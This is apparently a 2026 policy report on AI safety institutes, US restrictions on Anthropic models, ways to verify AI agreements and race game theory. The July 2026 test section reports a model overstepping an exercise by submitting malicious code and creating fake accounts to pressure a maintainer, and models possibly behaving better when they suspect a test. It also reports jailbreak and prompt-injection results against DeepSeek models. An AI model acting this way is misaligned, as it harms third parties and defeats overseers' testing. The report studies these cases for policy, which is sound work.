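On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known weaknesses.

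The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the order's most probable legal basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but never to shut out all foreigners.

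In the previous weeks, AISI had attacked Fable's safeguards alongside the US government and private testers. According to Anthropic, none of them had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Washington then acted on evidence it did not publish, so a foreign institute could not check whether officials had exaggerated the danger. The order's wording also covered AISI's British staff, and public accounts mention no exemption for them. Downing Street asked for a British exemption, but Washington reportedly answered that there was "zero chance" (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*).

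The EU lost access to Mythos within days of negotiating it. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of American companies and agencies. It withdrew the order four days later, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide on 1 July. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared emergency, without making the United States better prepared for one.

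CAISI's position is awkward too, because its parent, the Department of Commerce, issued the order. A foreign government reading a CAISI evaluation has to remember that the department employing the testers also promotes American exports and can take a model off the world market.

### September's interruption

By mid-July, even after the ban had ended, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

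Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had received it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed the story, which the Financial Times broke. It was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that Washington alone would review frontier models in future. Anthropic did not explain its decision. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra days earlier, so the case could have been an exception.

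Two weeks later it looked more like a policy. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. That is a reasonable aim when a model can break into computers, and it would justify a short delay. An American official gave Politico a broader reason, that the developers were "American companies".

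The administration dropped the request by 11 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI regained access after 17 days, but they seem to have counted from one newspaper report to another. If the interruption began with the launch of Mythos 5.1, it lasted nearly six weeks. Narayan, the British AI minister, had reportedly lobbied for the reversal. He was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), treated the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work.

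Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expects the trouble to return. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). An American official who thinks this way could see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

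His forecast may be too gloomy, since the White House backed down within weeks. But the autumn's events matter to any country that hopes to rely on AISI. Kenya or Norway would depend on a company's goodwill towards AISI and the US government's goodwill towards the UK, and could do little if either was withdrawn.

### New names and new missions

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, but the changes differed. In February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and work with the interior ministry on criminal misuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's subject but did not instruct it to favour any party.

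The American change went further. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI that June, he gave it the job of representing American interests abroad, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. These are normal aims for a commerce department, but they are hard to reconcile with neutrality because CAISI knows in advance which result its government would like.

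Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says on its website that its mission includes "sharing findings with allies". Australia will find that reassuring, but a government outside Britain's alliances may reasonably wonder what it would receive.

People also move between AISI and the prime minister's office. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, earlier advised Rishi Sunak on AI in Downing Street. Jade Leung was both the prime minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer until the end of September 2026, when she gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, an American policy research centre (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

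The new arrangement is somewhat looser than the old one, in which one person ran the institute's technical work and advised the prime minister on how to respond to it. Those close ties helped AISI become influential at home, and nothing suggests that Leung softened a finding. The directors' blunt letter to Andy Burnham in November is evidence that they are not timid. But the public read the letter because Burnham chose to release it, and another prime minister could have kept it private.

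American officials have apparently withheld at least one study. Wired reported in August 2025 that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had helped run an exercise in October 2024 in which outside experts found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. NIST never published the results. People involved told Wired that the agency had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration, which, if true, means that nobody had to forbid publication.

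### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

The clearest public test of CAISI's neutrality was its evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published at the end of September 2025. CAISI compared them with American models on 19 sets of tasks and found the DeepSeek models weaker, especially at software engineering and hacking.

The differences in security were larger. When attacked with a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

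Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, called CAISI's report a hit piece. He objected that CAISI had presented weak safeguards as a national-security threat without finding any hidden code or data sent to China.

The main security finding was probably right. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tested an earlier DeepSeek model with 50 harmful prompts, and it blocked none. But Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, failed on 96% of the same prompts. Lutnick drew a different conclusion, but a developer's effort on safeguards may matter more than its nationality.

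The choice of questions is harder to defend. In his AI Action Plan two months earlier, President Trump had told CAISI to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and CAISI ran no matching test for American official narratives. An institute can report every number honestly and still mislead if its government picks the questions. A foreign government should therefore ask who sets the research programme, as well as the five questions in the table. AISI has also tested DeepSeek, and its main finding, that the gap between open-weight and closed models in hacking is shrinking, did not make anyone in the West look good.

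### The July 2026 test

AISI has had to report on its own conduct as well. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise with Mythos 5, with internet access enabled and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model went beyond the exercise, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

The institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October. Its staff had replayed the scenario and found that the model attacked just as often when they told it the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better only because they suspected a test. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called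 the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

This is the best evidence so far that AISI will publish something embarrassing to itself. AISI published the result of its replays, and readers could compare its account with that of a company with different interests. But the full investigation appeared about three months after the event, and AISI was investigating itself. The maintainer could have lived in any country, and if a British government test harms someone in Brazil, the Brazilian government will want an investigator who does not work for the British cabinet.

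### Bodies that rivals have trusted

Seventeen states, including France and Germany, founded the International Bureau of Weights and Measures in 1875, four years after the Franco-Prussian War. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to it throughout the Cold War, and China joined in 1977. Member states share the cost and elect a committee of 18 people, all of different nationalities, which supervises the bureau and appoints its director. France set aside land near Paris for the bureau's offices but has no special control over its results.

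The bureau also coordinates a system that helps countries trust each other's national laboratories. Under an arrangement from 1999, laboratories take turns measuring the same object, such as a metal weight. Each submits its result and its uncertainty before it sees anyone else's. The organisers then publish how far each laboratory was from the agreed value, and countries use these comparisons to decide whose certificates to accept. Even a laboratory wholly owned by its government can earn trust this way, because the published comparisons would reveal a biased or careless measurement. The Network's joint tests of AI models resemble these comparisons, but its members have no lasting public record of how each one performed, and China does not take part.

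The nuclear test-ban treaty organisation in Vienna offers its raw data, as well as its analysis, to every state that has signed the treaty. The data come from a network planned to include 337 monitoring stations and laboratories in 89 countries, which detects signs of nuclear explosions in the ground, sea and air. Each state decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test, and a government that distrusts the organisation's analysts can hire its own.

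Host countries run the monitoring stations, so they can stop sending data. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian stations that might have detected radioactive particles did so. Russia said that sending data was voluntary, but every other member could see that the data had stopped, and this raised suspicion of Russia. AISI could raise similar suspicion of developers by publishing a list of the major models they had withheld from it.

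The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), outside Vienna, brought together scientists from East and West. Scientific bodies from 12 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and both German states, founded it in 1972. An American, Howard Raiffa, was its first director, and a Soviet official, Jermen Gvishiani, chaired its council. Its researchers built a computer model of acid rain that European governments used to negotiate a 1994 agreement on sulphur emissions. The governments trusted the model partly because national experts could check the data for their own countries.

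IIASA's members were academies, not governments, which helped it survive. When the Reagan administration stopped paying for American membership in the early 1980s, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the membership with private money. Britain's Royal Society left at about the same time.

AI institutes could copy several of these features. They could submit sealed results and publish every discrepancy, share raw logs with other governments, divide senior posts among rival countries, or let scientific academies join where governments won't. But none of the three offers a good precedent for the problem of access. Metrologists can send each other a weight, and earthquake waves cross borders, so other countries can record them without permission. The most capable AI models are on company servers, mostly in the United States, and no rule for electing a supervisory committee would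 give testers access to them.

### Reforms and what they would cost

**Independence by law.** In November 2024 Kyle promised legislation that would make the developers' voluntary agreements binding and put AISI at arm's length from ministers, but Parliament has passed no such law. One possible model is Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's economic forecasts. The finance minister needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. A similar law for AISI would take up parliamentary time, and the institute might lose some of the closeness to government that lets it see intelligence and warn a prime minister directly.

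The law governing the budget office did not stop the government of Liz Truss from announcing large tax cuts in September 2022 without asking the office for a forecast. Parliament later gave the office the right to assess such plans on its own initiative. A law for AISI would need to protect its freedom to choose subjects and publish results, as well as its director's job.

**A legal right to test.** Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but companies might then launch late in Britain or not at all. The larger problem is that such a law would be much less useful against a reluctant White House than against a reluctant company, because it can't override an American export order. If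 Washington repeated its June directive, Anthropic would have to break one country's law or leave the British market.

Joint staffing would let evaluators from countries such as Kenya or Brazil work on tests at AISI and then tell colleagues at home whether to trust the results. It is the cheapest reform, costing little more than salaries, travel and security checks. Staff from rival countries would have to avoid classified work, and American rules might bar them from some models because of their nationality. They could still help test open-weight models and score results in their own languages.

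An institute owned by many governments would do best on appointments, money and publication. It would be slow to set up, because the governments would have to agree on a site, a budget and rules for secrets. It would also be fairly expensive, though the test-ban organisation, which costs its members roughly $130 million a year, is a far larger operation than any AI institute. Even a neutral institute might have no models to test, because American officials who hesitated to share models with Britain would hesitate much more over a body with Chinese staff. A small institute would avoid that problem by starting with open-weight models, and could ask for more access once it had a reputation.

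Cavanaugh and Camilleri would prefer AISI to depend less on early access. They see it as a possible "honest broker" because neither AI superpower created it, and they want it to work on subjects such as verification and tracing what AI agents do. They also suggest that it help set requirements for private testing firms, which Britain's accreditation service could then certify. Other national institutes, including the one in the United States, already use AISI's evaluation software, Inspect. The plan needs no permission from Washington, but it would stretch AISI's staff, whom they describe as the institute's most critical asset, and leave other countries without an outside check on the most dangerous unreleased models.

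Of these reforms, joint staffing and legal protection for publication look the most worthwhile for now. Britain could begin both without American consent, and they would improve the institute that already has better access than any other outside the United States.

### What would settle the question

AISI, CAISI, Singapore's institute and a Chinese laboratory could each test the same open-weight models now, submit sealed results and publish all of them with their logs. They would not need a developer's permission. If the results agreed within the stated uncertainty, governments would have good reason to trust the measurements, whatever they thought of the institutes' owners. It would also be useful to learn whether CAISI and the Chinese laboratory disagreed mainly about each other's models.

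Trust in what the institutes choose to publish needs a harder test. London-based Google DeepMind is very important to Britain's hopes for its AI industry. If AISI found a serious danger in a DeepMind model and published the finding over a minister's objection, foreign governments would learn more about its independence than they could from any statute. The test for access is whether AISI still gets the next model that the US government would prefer to keep to itself.

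## Can compliance with an AI agreement be verified?

Even an institute that every government trusted could test only the models that developers showed it. The parties to an agreement would also need to know whether anyone had trained or used a model in secret. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board defines verification as independent confirmation of how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly. Some of this is possible now and some may never be, so whether compliance can be verified depends on what governments promise each other.

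### What each duty requires

A promise to test a model before release is the easiest to check. The tester can record a hash of the model, a short string computed from its file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the released model has the same hash, it is the one the tester examined, though the match does not show whether the test was any good. Anyone can compare the hashes for an open-weight model, but for a closed one an inspector or a trusted device has to do it inside the company.

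A promise to report incidents is harder to check, because nobody can prove that nothing happened. Investigators would mostly have to start with a victim who noticed an intrusion, then read the developer's logs to learn when its staff first knew. In the Australian case, the logs could show how much of the twelve-week delay came after OpenAI had discovered the problem. Some unreported incidents would never be discovered, but that may be tolerable, since a country gains little from hiding one.

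Researchers have worked most on verifying limits on training compute, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed the first detailed system. Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained, and the developer would keep enough records to prove how it had produced each snapshot. Governments would also monitor chip sales so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips. The system would leave consumer devices alone and keep models and data confidential. Most later proposals build on these ideas.

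The hardest promise to check is that AI will not improve itself without human direction. Permitted and forbidden research can use the same chips and much of the same code, and differ only in who made the decisions. AI already does much of the work of building AI, so a rule would have to define what people must still do. If a researcher approves forty AI-designed experiments in a minute, it is unclear whether a human is directing the research. In a 2026 report, IFP, a Washington think tank, considered a similar rule that would allow reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) only when the aim was to make a model safer. IFP thought this rule might be impossible to verify even in principle. Governments would probably have to settle for something observable, such as a rule that only a person can start a large training run.

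*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification for large data centres into four parts. The parties have to confirm that declared work is what the developer says it is, that the declared models meet the rules, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest part, so excellent monitoring of known sites is of little use if hidden ones are easy to run.

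### Chip registries and sales records

A registry would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and that only three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to its data centre.

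Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Governments could start a chip registry now from manufacturers' sales records. It would disclose how much computing power each company and country has, which is sensitive information but of little help in building a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), considers tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

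But a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. According to IFP, the White House has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand, which it rented through a cloud service. Even a perfect registry would have shown only that those chips were in Thailand, not that a Chinese company was training a model on them. Cloud companies would therefore also have to keep records of their large customers.

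### Satellite images and power meters

Satellites can look for data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip released in 2022, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an automated classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings.

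Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they thought the largest would be difficult to hide. Their lower figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records help find large, steady users of power, but these include smelters and cryptocurrency mines. Both methods reveal little about a data centre, and neither can show what it is computing.

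A power meter inside a declared data centre can help detect undeclared training. In most large training runs, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for this rhythm in a passive meter's readings. It could find training hidden among work that the operator had declared as inference (running finished models). Over a long run, it caught most disguised training within a day, although one form of disguise made it less effective.

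*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a bench test of whether the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip can confirm what its operator says it is doing. Verification would be harder in a real data centre, which may have 100,000 chips and an operator who wants to distort the readings. Meters don't read code or data, so states may accept them more readily than they would accept inspectors, but a long record of power use would still reveal how busy a laboratory was.

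### Inspectors on site

Inspectors could start work as soon as governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. This confirms the registry but does not show what the chips are doing.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes much deeper access. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could examine the jobs that use the most compute and check how long AI agents work without supervision and whether an AI system has started a training run. Such inspections are the most convincing method so far for checking a ban on unsupervised self-improvement, and they need no new technology.

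The inspectors would also learn many of the companies' trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that these secrets already leak through spies, departing employees and published research. That is partly true, but a government that expects some theft will still try to limit it. The US government recently hesitated to let even British testers see new models before its own officials had checked them. AI Frontiers also points out that American and Russian inspectors counted each other's nuclear warheads for decades. But inspectors can do that without learning how to build a warhead, while someone who reads an AI company's code may learn a lot about how to build its models.

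### Records from the hardware

Most technical research on verification aims to give inspectors the evidence they need without revealing secrets to them. Baker and colleagues examine one method that resembles a tax audit.

1. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model and a record of the data it used.
2. It gives the other side hashes of these records, which reveal nothing but prevent it from changing the records later.
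3. The other side picks a few stretches of the training at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats those stretches and checks that each snapshot leads to the next.
5. The other side compares the total declared work with what the chips could have done in that time. A large gap would suggest undeclared work.

Both sides have to trust the computer that repeats the work, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order" for rival states. The two sides also have to trust whatever produces the records.

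The AI chips themselves could verify compliance. Some already offer "confidential computing", which runs approved code on data that neither party can read and signs the result. This would give the clearest view of what a chip had done. But Baker and colleagues found that researchers with small budgets had repeatedly broken similar protections made by leading companies. Manufacturers often can't repair such a flaw once they have made the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

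Separate devices avoid some of these problems because they can be simpler and both sides can inspect the design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device, not yet built, that would sit at the edge of a data centre and hash all data going in or out. It concludes that hardware already on sale could handle sites with more than 100,000 chips, and that the data storage needed would be a negligible fraction of the cost of a modern data centre.

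Another design puts a small guard processor next to each AI chip in a sealed case. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the processor could record how much compute and which data a training run used, and would erase its secret keys if anyone broke in. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Systems that would require several parties to approve a training run cryptographically are further away, and nobody has built a prototype.

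### Outside evaluations and whistleblowers

Chip records can show how much compute went into a model, but someone has to test the model to find out whether it can help make a weapon. AISI has piloted the use of confidential computing for safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Ideally, this method hides the model's weights from the tester and the test questions from the developer.

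This method is ready for small trials, though Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current protections. Evaluations are also limited because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove that the model lacks it.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company left out of its declarations, such as a secret model or an incident that managers decided not to report. Programmes to protect and reward them need no new technology, and governments already run them in other fields. Baker and colleagues recommend confidential channels with a narrow scope, so that an engineer can report a violation without publishing the company's secrets. How well this works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. It would probably work less well in China than in the United States, because an engineer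 who exposed a secret state project in China would take a much greater personal risk.

Intelligence agencies can search for violations without the other side's consent. IFP expects them to play a large part if governments want an agreement before the technical methods are ready. The agencies' evidence is hard to share with other countries because doing so may reveal the source.

### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

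Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 running at about 40% of its peak speed performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a run at the limit takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. If efficiency triples each year, the rate cited in support of MIRI's draft treaty, the same capability would need only about 3,200 chips two years later.

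Both assumptions now look too cautious. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are roughly two and a half times as fast, so at the same 40% they would sustain about 10¹⁵ operations per second. IFP says training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold each year. The table shows how many chips a developer would need to reach the same capability in 100 days.

| Assumptions | Now | After one year | After two years |
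|---|---|---|---|
| H100 speed, efficiency triples each year | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 |
| Blackwell speed, efficiency triples each year | 11,600 | 3,900 | 1,300 |
| Blackwell speed, efficiency rises tenfold each year | 11,600 | 1,200 | 120 |

Satellites reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s or more. The training run in the example would need fewer H100s than that in just under a year if efficiency tripled annually, and in less than six months if it rose tenfold annually. The tenfold figure is uncertain, and some improvements may help only very large training runs. But even annual tripling would create serious difficulties within the life of most treaties.

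To keep the same capability out of reach, negotiators would have to lower the limit from 10²⁶ FLOP to about 10²⁵ after two years at the slower rate, or to 10²⁴ at the faster one. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four existing proposals to cap training compute and found limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a wider gap than either of these reductions. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, a training run at the lowest of these limits could in three years match what a run at the highest can achieve today.

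Each reduction would also mean inspecting more data centres. A 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite put the number above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at between 10,000 and 30,000. Inspectors could regularly visit every site above 10 megawatts, but could hardly do so for every site above 0.1 megawatts.

Falling compute needs weaken the monitoring of known chips much less than the search for hidden ones, because inspectors can watch every known chip however low the limit becomes. The search is therefore likely to fail first. If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Every year of untracked sales makes that search harder, which is a good reason to start registering chips before anyone agrees on a limit.

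A fixed compute limit is therefore most useful as a temporary trigger for closer inspection. Even a limit that was lowered on a schedule would miss some progress, because a trained model can often solve harder problems when given more compute to reason with.

### Inspection and secrecy

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit, but they could also use a visit to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from science.

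A missile silo is easier to inspect than a fermenter, because a silo is large and has one purpose, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI data centres in between. They are large and visible, but one site may run commercial chatbots, military planning and intelligence analysis on the same chips. An inspector who checks whether a training run stayed below a limit may also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power in a war.

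Better technology may not solve this. An AI system that can spot a forbidden training run in power records may also work out a laboratory's research schedule from them, and a rival could keep the records until it had a system that could extract more. A government that fears this will share less. The other side then grows more doubtful and its domestic critics demand stricter checks, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Daley recommends letting the inspected country see exactly what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but accepts that this would only slow the cycle.

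The most ambitious answer is a neutral data centre that the rival governments would build and guard together. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford, describes it in detail. A developer would first send hashes of its models, code and data from its own site, then load the originals into the neutral data centre. The machines there would check that the originals matched the hashes, run the other side's secret tests and release only the results, so neither side would see the other's secrets.

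A building that held the most valuable models of both countries would be an extraordinary target for spies. IFP warns that some verification equipment also gives attackers new ways into a data centre. A company may have to choose between making its site as secure as possible and making it as easy to verify as possible.

### A public institute as a trusted tester

A public institute could write the secret tests and run them in the neutral data centre. It could also test the meters and other monitoring devices, and publish how often each one missed a violation or raised a false alarm. The second job may be more useful, because both governments need those error rates before they can decide how much doubt to accept. An institute could start this work without access to anyone's unreleased models.

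tomsmilton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, argues that Britain should build on AISI's reputation and its access to models to become a leader in the field. Britain has the staff to contribute, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let British civil servants decide whether its rival has cheated. AISI could more realistically work as one of several testers. For example, it could examine the same power meter as an American and a Chinese laboratory, with each team trying to identify workloads that the others had chosen.

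Other countries would also have to take part in verification. IFP points out that both American and Chinese developers use large amounts of compute in third countries. IFP wants the Network to work on verification methods with similar institutes elsewhere, including China's.

### How long would a working system take?

Experts disagree widely, partly because they have different verification systems in mind. AI Frontiers argues that governments could verify a slowdown now if they let inspectors into the companies. Harack and colleagues assume that states will insist on protecting their secrets, and conclude that rules on what data centres compute are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design, build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months, whereas new features inside AI chips would take several years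 to spread.

Scher and Thiergart also expected most methods to need years of research. Baker and colleagues give no date, but warn that until there is substantial progress, determined states could probably get around the technical methods. IFP estimates, in what it calls an optimistic count, that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. The field may grow, since more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development.

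The five-year estimate seems reasonable for a system that protects secrets, if governments start funding it now. Relying on inspectors is faster, but it requires openness that neither the US nor China has shown any sign of accepting.

A pilot data centre could settle much of the technical disagreement. IFP proposes building one that runs the kind of work leading developers do, under full monitoring and at reasonable cost, while intelligence agencies look for ways to defeat the checks. It also proposes a contest on smaller clusters, in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching others who cheat.

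The most persuasive version would combine the two and include American and Chinese specialists. Each team would try to hide a forbidden training run from the other's monitors and to steal secrets through the monitoring equipment. The system would pass if it caught nearly all the forbidden runs within days, raised few false alarms, leaked nothing valuable and barely slowed the permitted work. IFP concedes that no contest could match what a major power would try against a real agreement. A pilot also could not show whether either country had another, undeclared data centre.

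## Do the leading states have reason to bind themselves?

Even perfect monitoring would be of little use if both governments preferred to race. Each leading state has to judge whether a limit would make it better off, and that depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. Economists study such decisions as games, which set out what each side gets from every combination of choices.

### A two-state race

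The game below uses made-up numbers for illustration. Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both restrain, each gets 6. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, neither gains a lasting advantage and each gets 5. Racing can also cause a disaster that reduces each state's payoff by 20, even if only one raced. The probability of disaster is q if both race and q/2 if only one does.

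The table shows a state's average payoff after subtracting the expected cost of disaster.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 6 | −10q |
| Race | 10 − 10q | 5 − 20q |

If the other state restrains itself, racing is better when 10 − 10q is more than 6, which means q is below 0.4. If the other state races, racing is better when 5 − 20q is more than −10q, which means q is below 0.5. As the danger rises, a state therefore does best to race when q is below 0.4, to match the other state's choice when q is between 0.4 and 0.5, and to restrain itself when q is above 0.5.

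| Value of q | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 1 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 0.45 | 6 | 5.5 | −4.5 | −4 | Do what the other does |
| 0.60 | 6 | 4 | −6 | −7 | Restrain, whatever the other does |

When q is 0.2, both states race and get 1 each, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When q is 0.45, two states that trust each other can both hold back, but each will race if it expects the other to. When q is 0.6, a state should hold back even if its rival is racing, because joining in would add more danger than advantage.

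No government knows q, so each has to act on its own estimate. Suppose American leaders put q at 0.2 and Chinese leaders put it at 0.45. The Americans race and the Chinese match them, though only the Americans wanted a race. The more worried government therefore has good reason to share its evidence of danger with its rival.

The size of the disaster matters as much as its probability. If each state lost 200 instead of 20, the two thresholds would fall from 40% and 50% to 4% and 5%. Someone who thinks AI might cause human extinction can therefore favour restraint at fairly low odds, while someone who expects a bad but recoverable accident can prefer to race at the same odds.

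Verification makes cheating less attractive. Suppose both states have promised restraint, and each has some chance of catching a secret training run early enough to start racing too. When q is 0.2, a state that cheats gets 8 if undetected and 1 if caught, so cheating is worse than restraint once the chance of detection exceeds about 29%. If leaders saw no danger, the chance would have to exceed 80%. Even a mediocre monitoring system could therefore sustain an agreement between two worried governments, but it would not be enough to start one, because a state that expects its rival to race will still race.

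### The first race model and its critics

Much of this reasoning goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published in a journal in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every team with nothing, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes in restating the model.

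The model also includes "enmity", or how much a team minds losing to a rival. At 0, a team would be as happy for its rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%.

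Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can make a disaster more likely, and so can knowing more about everyone's capabilities. The second finding doesn't directly apply to verification, because the teams in the model have made no agreement. Learning that a rival is keeping its promise should reassure a team, but learning how close the rival is to winning can encourage the team to cut corners. A monitoring system could therefore do harm if it revealed rivals' progress but not whether they were complying.

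Later models changed the assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers must complete a number of steps to reach a dominant AI, and unsafe developers move faster but take on added risk. Whether being unsafe benefits a developer depends on how close the dominant AI is. If that is right, leaders will be most tempted to cut corners when they think they are about to win, which may also be when the systems are most dangerous.

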